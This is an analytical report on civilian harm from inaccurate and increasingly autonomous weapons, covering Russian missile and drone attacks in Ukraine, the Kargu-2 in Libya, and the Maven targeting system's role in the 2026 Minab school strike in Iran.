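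In a city, strong radar echoes come from every direction, because metal roofs, bridges, cranes and railway wagons all reflect well, as do the right angles where walls meet streets. The strongest echo may come from whichever large metal surface faces the missile. A crew can instead rely on the missile's gyroscopes to guide it to a set of coordinates, but the gyroscopes' errors build up during the flight.

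19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that only half of Kh-22 missiles land within 600 metres of the aiming point. If the misses follow the usual bell curve in each direction, the share landing within *r* metres is 1 − 2^(−(*r*/600)²). About one missile in 50 would then land within 100 metres, and about two in three would miss by 450 metres or more. Andreikovets, in *British intelligence explained the arrival of Kh-22 missiles over Ukraine*, points out that the designers meant the missile to carry a nuclear charge. Such an explosion could disable a carrier from several hundred metres away, so accuracy mattered less for that purpose than it does when people live near the target.

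The S-300 has a different weakness against ground targets. It is designed to hit aircraft, which a ground radar tracks while guiding the missile close enough for its warhead to burst and spray them with fragments. When a crew fires at a building, the radar has no aircraft to track, so the missile can only fly towards coordinates. The warhead weighs roughly 130 to 150 kilograms, and its fragments are deadly to people in the open but do little damage to a solid factory or bunker.

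In July 2022 the British Ministry of Defence said that Russia was using more air-defence missiles against ground targets because it was critically short of ground-attack missiles. It warned that the crews probably had little training for such missions. On 30 September 2022, missiles hit a line of civilian cars outside Zaporizhzhia and killed about 30 people. Ukrainian officials identified the missiles as S-300s, while Russian-appointed officials blamed Ukraine.

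### Kremenchuk and Dnipro

On the afternoon of 27 June 2022, a missile hit a busy shopping centre in Kremenchuk, in central Ukraine. A second landed minutes later at a factory whose boundary is less than 40 metres from the shopping centre. Ukraine's air force identified both as Kh-22s, while British intelligence thought the first was probably a Kh-32, an upgraded version.

Russia's defence ministry said its forces had struck Western weapons stored at the factory, that exploding munitions had set fire to the shopping centre, and that the centre was closed. Human Rights Watch (2022), whose researchers visited over the next two days, showed that the last two claims were false. Staff and shoppers confirmed that the centre was open, and a security camera had filmed the missile hitting it directly. The researchers also walked through the factory and found old machinery but no munitions, though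 they could not rule out past military use of the site.

The two missiles landed about 450 metres apart, but that is little evidence of where the crews aimed. At the accuracy 19FortyFive reports, two missiles aimed at the same point would typically land about 850 metres apart. The crews may have aimed both missiles at the factory, or both at the shopping centre, and missed with one. The seeker might have locked onto the centre's large roof, though nobody has shown that it did. Even if Russia's account of the intended target is true, its planners fired a missile that usually misses by hundreds of metres at a site right next to a crowd of shoppers.

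On 14 January 2023, five bombers each fired a Kh-22, according to Ukraine's air force. One missile destroyed part of a nine-storey block of flats in Dnipro. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported ten days later that it had killed 46 people, including six children. Some of the dead had been walking past the building.

Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's envoy to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the missile had been heading for an energy facility when Ukrainian air defences shot it down over the housing (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). Oleksiy Arestovych, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had suggested something similar on the night of the attack, but withdrew the claim and resigned.

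Ukraine's air force replied that it had nothing that could shoot down a Kh-22. It said Russia had fired more than 210 of them since the invasion and none had been intercepted (Euromaidan Press, *Russians demolished Dnipro highrise with Kh-22 missile that Ukraine can’t shoot down*, 2023). Three years later, Ukrainian crews shot down nine of 12 Kh-22s fired at Kyiv (Romanenko, *Unprecedented case*, 2026). These interceptions are consistent with the earlier denial, because Ukraine received its first Patriot batteries three months after the Dnipro attack. The missile more likely missed its target, since the air force said it could miss by hundreds of metres even without interference.

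### Shortage, indifference or intent

British intelligence thought Russia used anti-ship missiles against land targets because it was running out of accurate modern missiles, according to Ukrinform's *Russia using 'inaccurate' air-launch anti-ship missiles*. Experts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, thought Russia did so to save its precise missiles for an emergency (Espreso's *Kh-22 missile*).

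The figures fit the think tank's explanation better. In October 2022, nearly four months after the Kremenchuk attack, Ukraine's defence ministry estimated that Russia still had 272 Kalibr cruise missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons technology. The Kalibr is much more accurate than the Kh-22. Russia was therefore rationing its precise missiles but had not run out. By the time of the January 2026 attack on Kyiv, Russian factories had also greatly increased their output of accurate missiles.

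A shortage explains why crews loaded an anti-ship missile, but not why planners sent it into a city. They could have saved the inaccurate missiles for airfields and depots in open country, where a miss would probably hit a field. The British Air Ministry also faced poor accuracy in 1942, and ordered crews to aim at larger targets. No comparable Russian order is public, so the motive has to be inferred from what the forces did.

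The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2023) points to indifference to civilian harm. The Commission, a panel of three experts, investigated 25 attacks with explosive weapons in populated areas. It named four types of weapon whose use in such areas had led to indiscriminate attacks: Kh-22 and Kh-32 missiles, unguided bombs, cluster munitions and rocket launchers. It counted 21 dead at Kremenchuk and judged that attack indiscriminate. Several of the attacks it studied, with various weapons, hit places where hundreds of civilians were sheltering or waiting. A basic check of the target should have revealed the civilians' presence. The Commission found "a pattern of disregard" for the duty to minimise civilian harm.

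Intent is harder to establish with such an inaccurate weapon, because where it lands is poor evidence of where the crew aimed. Investigators would need the coordinates the crew entered or the orders they received. The inaccuracy helps a government deny an attack on civilians, but it is not a legal defence. Firing a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target is unlawful even if the crew hoped to hit one. On the public evidence, the attacks on Kremenchuk and Dnipro were at least reckless, but it remains unproven that anyone meant to hit the shoppers or residents.

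### The Harpy, a drone that attacks radars

Weapons that home on a target by themselves are much older than drones. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to follow German submarines in 1943. Such weapons responded to one narrow kind of signal.

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, works on the same principle. It looks like a cross between a missile and a small aircraft. Soldiers launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it can circle there for up to nine hours. If its receiver picks up the emissions of an air-defence radar, the Harpy dives into the source without a person approving that particular target. Radar crews often switch off their radars when they expect an attack, but the Harpy's long flight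 time lets it wait for them to switch the radars on again.

Autonomous weapons of this sort caused relatively little alarm. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why older air-defence guns caused little: they stayed in one place, their users stood nearby, and their target profiles were simple. The Harpy lacks the first two advantages, since it flies far from its users, who do not know exactly where it will strike. But its target profile is still simple. As Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, remarked, a child in the street will not have a powerful radar in a backpack.

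A simple target profile keeps the Harpy from attacking people who have no radar near them, but it doesn't protect people standing beside a radar, because the signal gives no information about who is there. Extending the Harpy to new targets would require different sensors, which its manufacturer provided in a later model, the Harop. The Harop carries a camera and lets an operator choose what to hit. In April 2016, Armenian officials said that an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus carrying volunteers to the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. The camera made it possible to target a bus, although a person probably chose this one.

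### What the United Nations reported about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, relies on images rather than radar signals. An operator can fly it into a target manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its maker, STM, advertised software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." A target profile for a person could easily match a child, unlike the Harpy's profile.

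In 2021 the STM Kargu-2 drone became famous as possibly the first machine to hunt people without supervision. The claim came from two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there. The report covered an offensive that Libya's UN-backed government launched on 27 March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without a data link to their operators, which it believed gave them a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

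The wording is less definite than the headlines were. The word "or" means that ordinary remote-controlled drones may have carried out the attacks. "Programmed to" describes what the weapons could do without a data link. The panel did not say that the link was off when anyone was hit, or that a Kargu-2 had killed a person. The phrase "significant casualties", which appears shortly afterwards in the report, refers to Pantsir air-defence vehicles that the drones had destroyed, though The Verge, a technology site, took it to mean Haftar's fighters.

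*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by Rešlová published by the ICRC, reprints two experts' differing readings of the passage. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said we do not know whether it did. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

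The panel was poorly placed to settle the matter. It worked mostly at a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied heavily on witnesses and social media, according to the French military site Theatrum Belli. To prove that a drone was flying without an operator, someone would have had to monitor its radio link at the time. STM later denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes (Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*), which is hard to reconcile with its own advertising.

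The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a drone advertised as having these abilities had reached a battlefield, but it does little to show that the drone chose a human victim. Better-equipped inspectors might not have learned much more afterwards because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like one flown by hand.

### Kherson, where operators chose their victims

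Around Kherson, Russian drone operators clearly chose the victims themselves. Russian troops withdrew from the city to the opposite bank of the Dnipro in November 2022, and from July 2024 their drone operators systematically attacked civilians on the Ukrainian side. The main evidence is in *They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission's investigators interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos, and established the locations of 124 of them.

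The operators mostly used civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers modify them to carry explosives, and the same type of drone has dropped tear gas elsewhere on the front. DJI says its products are not for military use and that it stopped selling to both countries in April 2022, but a manufacturer has little control over drones that buyers can get through other dealers and modify.

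Each drone sent live video to its operator, and the attacks usually took place in daylight. The operators followed people walking dogs, cycling to work or waiting for a bus, and dropped explosives on them. Sometimes they waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors, which probably made the blast deadlier. In October 2024, a drone hit an ambulance that had come for a wounded woman in the village of Veletenske. When a second ambulance arrived, another drone set it on fire and the driver burned to death.

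The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes it investigated. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units posted the drones' footage, often with threats. According to one post in July 2024, "any movement is a target" inside what the channels called the red zone. The Commission concluded that the operators had meant to kill civilians and that the attacks amounted to war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder.

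By October 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had documented drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of river, and local authorities had counted over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) traces the drone units to a single formation, the Dnepr group of forces. Its commander, Mikhail Teplinsky, reports directly to Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces. In July 2025 Teplinsky told the defence minister about a system for controlling the group's drones "according to a unified plan".

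These findings make it very unlikely that the attacks were the work of a few operators acting outside their commanders' control. The commanders could see the attacks on public channels for months, and the Commission found no sign that anyone had tried to stop them. Russia accuses Ukraine of using drones to attack civilians on the occupied bank. The Commission could not reach a conclusion about this because Russia gave it no access and answered none of its questions.

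The attacks have since become much more frequent. In August 2024 the region's governor reported about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days, or about 770 a week. In October 2026 he put the number at up to 6,500 a week (Mukhina, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*, 2026). The 2026 figure is a peak and both are his own counts, but they suggest a several-fold increase. In September 2026, local officials said Russian attacks of all kinds were killing or injuring around 20 people a day (ABC News, *'The basement saved me'*, 2026).

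The attacks in Kherson suggest that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. The operators had a clear picture of the target and time to look at it, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. They correctly identified civilians and then attacked them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor", software that blocks unlawful attacks, and a drone that attacked only tanks would not have attacked the cyclists.

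But whoever controls a drone also controls its software. A commander who wants to empty a city could choose a target profile that includes every car, and would then need fewer people willing to watch a victim and press a button. The Commission proved intent largely from the live video that operators had used. If software selected the targets, investigators would need its settings and records, which the army that fired the drone would hold.

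### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

The operators at Kherson, like most drone pilots on both sides, depend on a radio link to steer the drone and watch its video on a screen or through goggles. A jammer interrupts the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

A drone's radio link to its pilot is most likely to fail in the last few seconds of an attack, when the pilot needs it most. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, mounted on the vehicle it is attacking. The jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. A hill or a row of houses may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

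Engineers can counter jamming by changing frequencies, using directional aerials or connecting the drone to its pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. The remaining option is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Each new jammer gives the other side's engineers a practical reason to add a little more software, so both armies can end up with drones that fly without a pilot even if neither decides that machines should choose whom to kill.

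Civilians are also harder to protect from drones that can complete an attack without a signal. Ukrainian forces use jammers to protect Kherson, and these are much less useful against such drones.

### What the guidance recognises

In the simplest form of autonomous final guidance, the pilot marks an object on the video screen, and the software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame, steering the drone to keep it in the centre. The software does not identify the object, so it would follow a tractor just as well as a tank. More advanced systems use a classifier trained on labelled pictures, which can pick out objects that resemble tanks, lorries or people.

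| Guidance | Who chooses the target | What the software matches | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | The pilot marks one object | The marked patch of the picture | Switches to a similar object that passes in front |
| Assisted recognition | The pilot chooses among objects that the software highlights | Shapes from its training pictures | Misses a covered tank or highlights a tractor |
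| Independent search | The software chooses within a set area | Shapes from its training pictures | Attacks a civilian lorry that resembles a military one |

Only independent search clearly makes the drone an autonomous weapon, because with the other two a person still selects the particular target. But lock-on lets the drone continue its attack after the link fails, when the pilot can no longer break it off if a child runs towards the vehicle. This is a small loss when only a few seconds remain, and artillery crews cannot recall a shell either. The loss grows if engineers let the drone lock on from further away, or search again after it loses the target.

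The Ukrainian company Aero Center makes partly autonomous drones. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, told Military Times in the spring of 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The company therefore leaves the strike to an operator's command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow".

Matviyuk's two objections concern opposite errors. Camouflage makes the software miss real targets, while civilians die when it flags something it should have ignored. As in the earlier classifier example, a less strict setting would reduce misses but increase false alarms, which may be tolerable on a stretch of front without civilians but disastrous in a town. Better training pictures would help with both errors, but the software's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has improved. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force program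 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence.

### How far such guidance is in use in 2026

Neither army publishes how many of its drones can finish an attack alone. The best public figures are from 2025. In July of that year, Auterion, a Western software company, said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of December. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so these kits would have equipped fewer than one in 100. The total share could be higher, because other companies sell similar kits and production has had more than a year to grow.

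Accounts of drones finding their own targets are harder to confirm. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at the University of Edinburgh, told Fleming that the drones Ukraine smuggled into Russia in June 2025 used machine learning to select, identify and strike targets. Ukrainian officials described less autonomy. President Zelensky said that 117 drones and 117 pilots took part, and Ukraine's security service said software took over when a drone lost its signal. The targets included Tu-22M3s, the bombers that fire the Kh-22. Large aircraft parked on known airfields are among the easiest objects for a classifier to find.

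In the same month, Ukraine's military intelligence service said a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured V2Us, so it was well placed to describe the hardware, but it could learn less from them about how often Russian crews let the software choose targets. The UN panel faced the same difficulty in Libya.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for its 2026 article said it left the final decision to a person. That is useful evidence, but companies that let drones choose targets would have had reason to keep quiet, and manufacturers do not control how front-line units use their products. The evidence as a whole suggests that both sides regularly use lock-on guidance in combat, while independent search is probably still uncommon and limited to trials or unusually clear targets.

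This balance could shift quickly, because a unit may be able to move from lock-on to independent search by changing only the drone's software. Matviyuk does not object in principle to more autonomy. He thinks automatic targeting already works in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and his company is trying to reduce the operator's role. Better recognition would resolve his complaint about missed targets long before it made the software safe to use in a crowded street.

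## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab during the school day. At least 157 people died, including 123 children. The missiles flew to the coordinates that officers had assigned, unlike many of the Kh-22s that Russia fired at Ukrainian cities, which went astray. The officers thought the building belonged to a naval base, which would have been an ordinary target for a Tomahawk.

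The military had changed how it prepared targets, though it used the missile as before. The Maven Smart System, software that grew out of a project for sorting drone video, now helped officers attack more than 1,000 targets in a day. Over the previous year, the Pentagon had also lost most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths.

### From sorting video to planning strikes

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors marked the vehicles, buildings and people in thousands of frames, and engineers used these examples to train software to mark them itself. An analyst could then skip hours of empty road and watch only the moments when something appeared.

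Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Project Maven began by searching drone footage for hideouts "for possible attack", so supporting strikes was an aim from the beginning. Google, one of the first contractors, nevertheless said in 2018 that its software was for "non-offensive uses only", and let its contract lapse after thousands of employees objected to the work. At first, the software only pointed analysts to things worth looking at, and people did the remaining work to turn them into targets.

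Maven contributed to a deadly strike within about two and a half years of its launch. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid in October 2019 on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance aircraft watched al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat. He said that he and his two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

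The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show whether the people inside were hostile. The commander had to judge that from other information during a raid. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has since reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths in Shabibi's headline is weaker evidence that Maven caused harm, because the number of deaths also depends on how much the military bombs and where.

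By 2026 Maven had grown from marking objects in video and helping with target nomination to helping with most of the planning of a deliberate strike. Palantir, an American data company, makes the version used over Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it combines satellite images, radar, reports from informants and other data. Officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. The system can also suggest targets, help officers rank them, and compare ways of attacking them by the fuel and munitions needed.

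Officers still approve the strikes, so Maven, like Lavender in Gaza, is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon decided in March 2026, soon after the Minab strike, to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and pushed for its adoption by September.

### What Claude added

Maven also draws on large language models, programs that read and write text. One of them was Claude, made by Anthropic, an AI company that was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats the much larger claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

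These accounts are hard to reconcile. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, so it had little need for a chatbot to find a naval base. Claude may have helped to sort or rank entries already on the list, and someone could loosely call that suggesting targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing what to hit.

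The difference matters less for the school than it may seem, because the building had been in the target database as part of a military site for years before Claude existed. No public evidence shows that Claude summarised the file on the building. If it did, it probably repeated the error unless someone also gave it a newer source to compare.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had recently built a programme to prevent such mistakes. In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. A year later the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, including around 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and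 update the no-strike list. The plan also called for red teams, independent groups that challenge the assumptions behind an operation, partly to stop commanders from misidentifying targets.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, it had fully completed none of them, and some parts of the programme had regressed.

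| Part of the programme | Position by February 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Seven meetings since December 2022 | No further meetings by September 2025 |
| Shared database of civilian harm | On course for first use in October 2025 | The army stopped funding it |
| Civilian Protection Center | Open and advising commands | Lost many of its staff and leaders |
| Red-team training | The army had revived its course in 2023 | The army stopped funding instructors |
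| Commands' own policies | Drafts at five of ten commands | One command finished its policy, others waited |

The Trump administration caused only part of the delay. The department hired slowly, and more than a dozen of its organisations struggled to find qualified people. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. In February 2025 the inspector general's staff already thought ten actions might miss the deadline.

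That month, the acting head of policy and the secretary of the army each proposed to close the Center or shrink it drastically. The army also wanted to abolish the plan. Hegseth dismissed the services' top lawyers the same month. He had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but many officials behaved as if he had. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, and an official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme had gone, and that Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one before "a handful" of posts returned for the Iran campaign.

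Critics of the programme argued that it duplicated protections already in the law of war and in targeting procedures, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The first point has some merit, since the duty to verify a target is decades older than the plan and the ordinary procedure already included several checks that should have caught the error at Minab. But people have to carry out that duty, and the cuts removed some who would have spent months before a war checking places like Minab.

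Congress also requires the department by law to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the Center, so in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run the Center. The inspector general concluded that the department might fail to comply with its own policy without the missing staff and tools, and asked for a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy said no plan was needed. The Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, objected that the department still met its legal obligations, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

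### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects the country's Islamic system of government. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

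The school was also recognisable from above. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but the article largely summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. An official told the Associated Press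 that the people preparing targets did not know the building was a school (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026)).

The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the database, had given less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Intelligence officers are expected to check old data against newer satellite images. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The faults in the data therefore predated both the staff cuts and the use of Maven over Iran by years.

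Before the strike, officers had several more chances to catch the mistake:

- Warnings about old data. The military's target-development platform displayed repeated alerts telling users to verify outdated intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).
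- Vetting. American doctrine makes this step optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not clear whether anyone requested vetting.
- The no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center, told the Associated Press that Pentagon staff knew the list was out of date, and that the cuts had stopped the Center's work on updating it.
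- A final review. Albergotti writes that staff normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is not known whether anyone did so for Minab.

If CNN's sources are right, the ignored warnings are the most serious of these failures, because commanders who bypass a warning have accepted that some of their targets may be wrong. A missed note in an unconnected tool is a fault in the system, and the people who chose the target may never have had a chance to see it.

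### The strike

American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at about 9.45 a.m. local time. Teachers at the school in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools nationwide would close. The provincial governor said the missiles hit at 10.45, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) gives about the same time, but also includes a parent's account that would put the strike after 11.20.

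One father arrived early to fetch his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two young relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions.

By most accounts, two Tomahawks hit the school, although the Associated Press could not verify the number. Missiles struck at least five buildings in the compound. NPR (2026) was the first to report that the school was hit as part of a larger precision strike. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, the preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A cruise missile has no crew to notice children in a playground, so staff have to complete their checks before launch unless a drone or some other sensor is watching the target.

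The best-sourced death toll comes from Airwars, which identified 157 victims by name and puts the maximum at 168. Those named include 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 26 adults who worked at the school. A local prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children.

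President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. A video that the research group Bellingcat authenticated shows a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. By 11 March, American officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found US forces responsible.

### Was the software to blame?

Albergotti wrote on 18 March that people were to blame. His sources, mostly former officials and others familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who compiled the target list and missed the changes at the site. They thought AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because software could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet for the address. Just Security also notes that officials considered an AI error unlikely. Lawfare blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI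 plays a part.

Six months later, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's review, citing officials who had worked on it. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. No civilian-harm specialist had looked at the Minab site before the strike. With more than 1,000 targets to attack in 24 hours, staff had far less time to finalise each one than in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence on the site, but it did not.

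The two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Nobody has shown that Maven or Claude mistook a school for a barracks. People had created the wrong entry long before and failed to correct it. But people can rely too much on software even when it is working normally. If an officer expects a program to flag old data, the lack of a warning looks like confirmation, even if nobody designed the program to check for it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If so, some staff were relying on Maven for a safety check that its maker had never promised. That would be mission creep in the software's role, and it could have happened without anyone ordering it.

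Unlike the Patriot crew of 2003, who trusted an incorrect icon, some officers at Central Command apparently trusted the absence of a warning. That kind of trust is harder to notice because there is nothing to question.

Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development platform was already warning users about old data, they did not need a warning from Maven. The two groups of sources may be describing different people, or the warnings may have appeared in one system and not the other. Better software could help a great deal if staff were waiting for a warning that never came, but another warning would probably change little if commanders were already bypassing the existing ones.

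Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan unfairly treats this as close to an admission of fault, since a manufacturer can add a safety feature after an accident it did not cause. But the change does suggest that such a check was technically possible, so someone could have asked for it before the war. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

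The evidence that the staff cuts were a cause of the strike is good but incomplete. The cuts clearly left fewer people who might have caught the error. Former staff say they would have begun mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war. But the 2019 note went unseen the whole time the programme was growing, and Bryant says the no-strike list was already out of date while he worked there. A full team might have found the school, which was easy to find for anyone who looked, but it would also have had to check thousands of other sites.

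### Was there time to check?

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces reached 13,000 after a month, or roughly 430 a day. That is about the same rate as Israel's in the first five weeks of the Gaza war. Speed matters even if it doesn't change the accuracy of the target list. Suppose one entry in 500 is a formerly military building that is now civilian, and no one checks. The first 1,000 strikes would then hit about two such buildings, and 13,000 would hit about 26.

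Commanders had some reason to hurry. On the first day of a war, the enemy has not yet moved its missiles, ships and officers out of their usual bases, and Minab is only about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. But this is a better reason to rush a strike on a ship or a missile launcher than on a building, which cannot move. Officers who doubted the building's entry could have delayed the strike for a day or two. If they wanted to hit people or equipment inside before these were moved, they needed to know what was there that week, which they could not learn from old data.

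A rough calculation suggests that the military could have checked every target on the first day's list. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each of 1,000 targets with current satellite images, and worked 24 of the 48 hours before the attack, 42 analysts could have finished in time. At eight hours per target, the job would have needed about 330. The United States has thousands of people gathering intelligence and studying satellite images, so it probably had enough analysts, although the checks would have taken them away from other work.

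That matters legally because the duty of precaution, which Human Rights Watch (2026) invoked in its response to the strike, covers every feasible check. The rule on proportionality offers little protection in a case like this. Just Security observes that an officer who honestly believed the building was an empty military facility could expect few civilian deaths, so the strike would look proportionate. The legal question is then whether the officer took enough care to find out what the building was.

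In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to Crust News, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. The mission's wording matters because an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not normally a war crime. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings supports the mission's finding, since it suggests commanders knew they were taking a risk. But those warnings concerned old data on Iranian targets in general, and no one has shown that any commander knew there was a school at the site.

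The gains from such a fast campaign are also uncertain. In July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The campaign's results weaken the case for skipping checks to save time, particularly on targets that would still have been there the next week, though they do not show that a slower campaign would have done better.

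### The unpublished investigation

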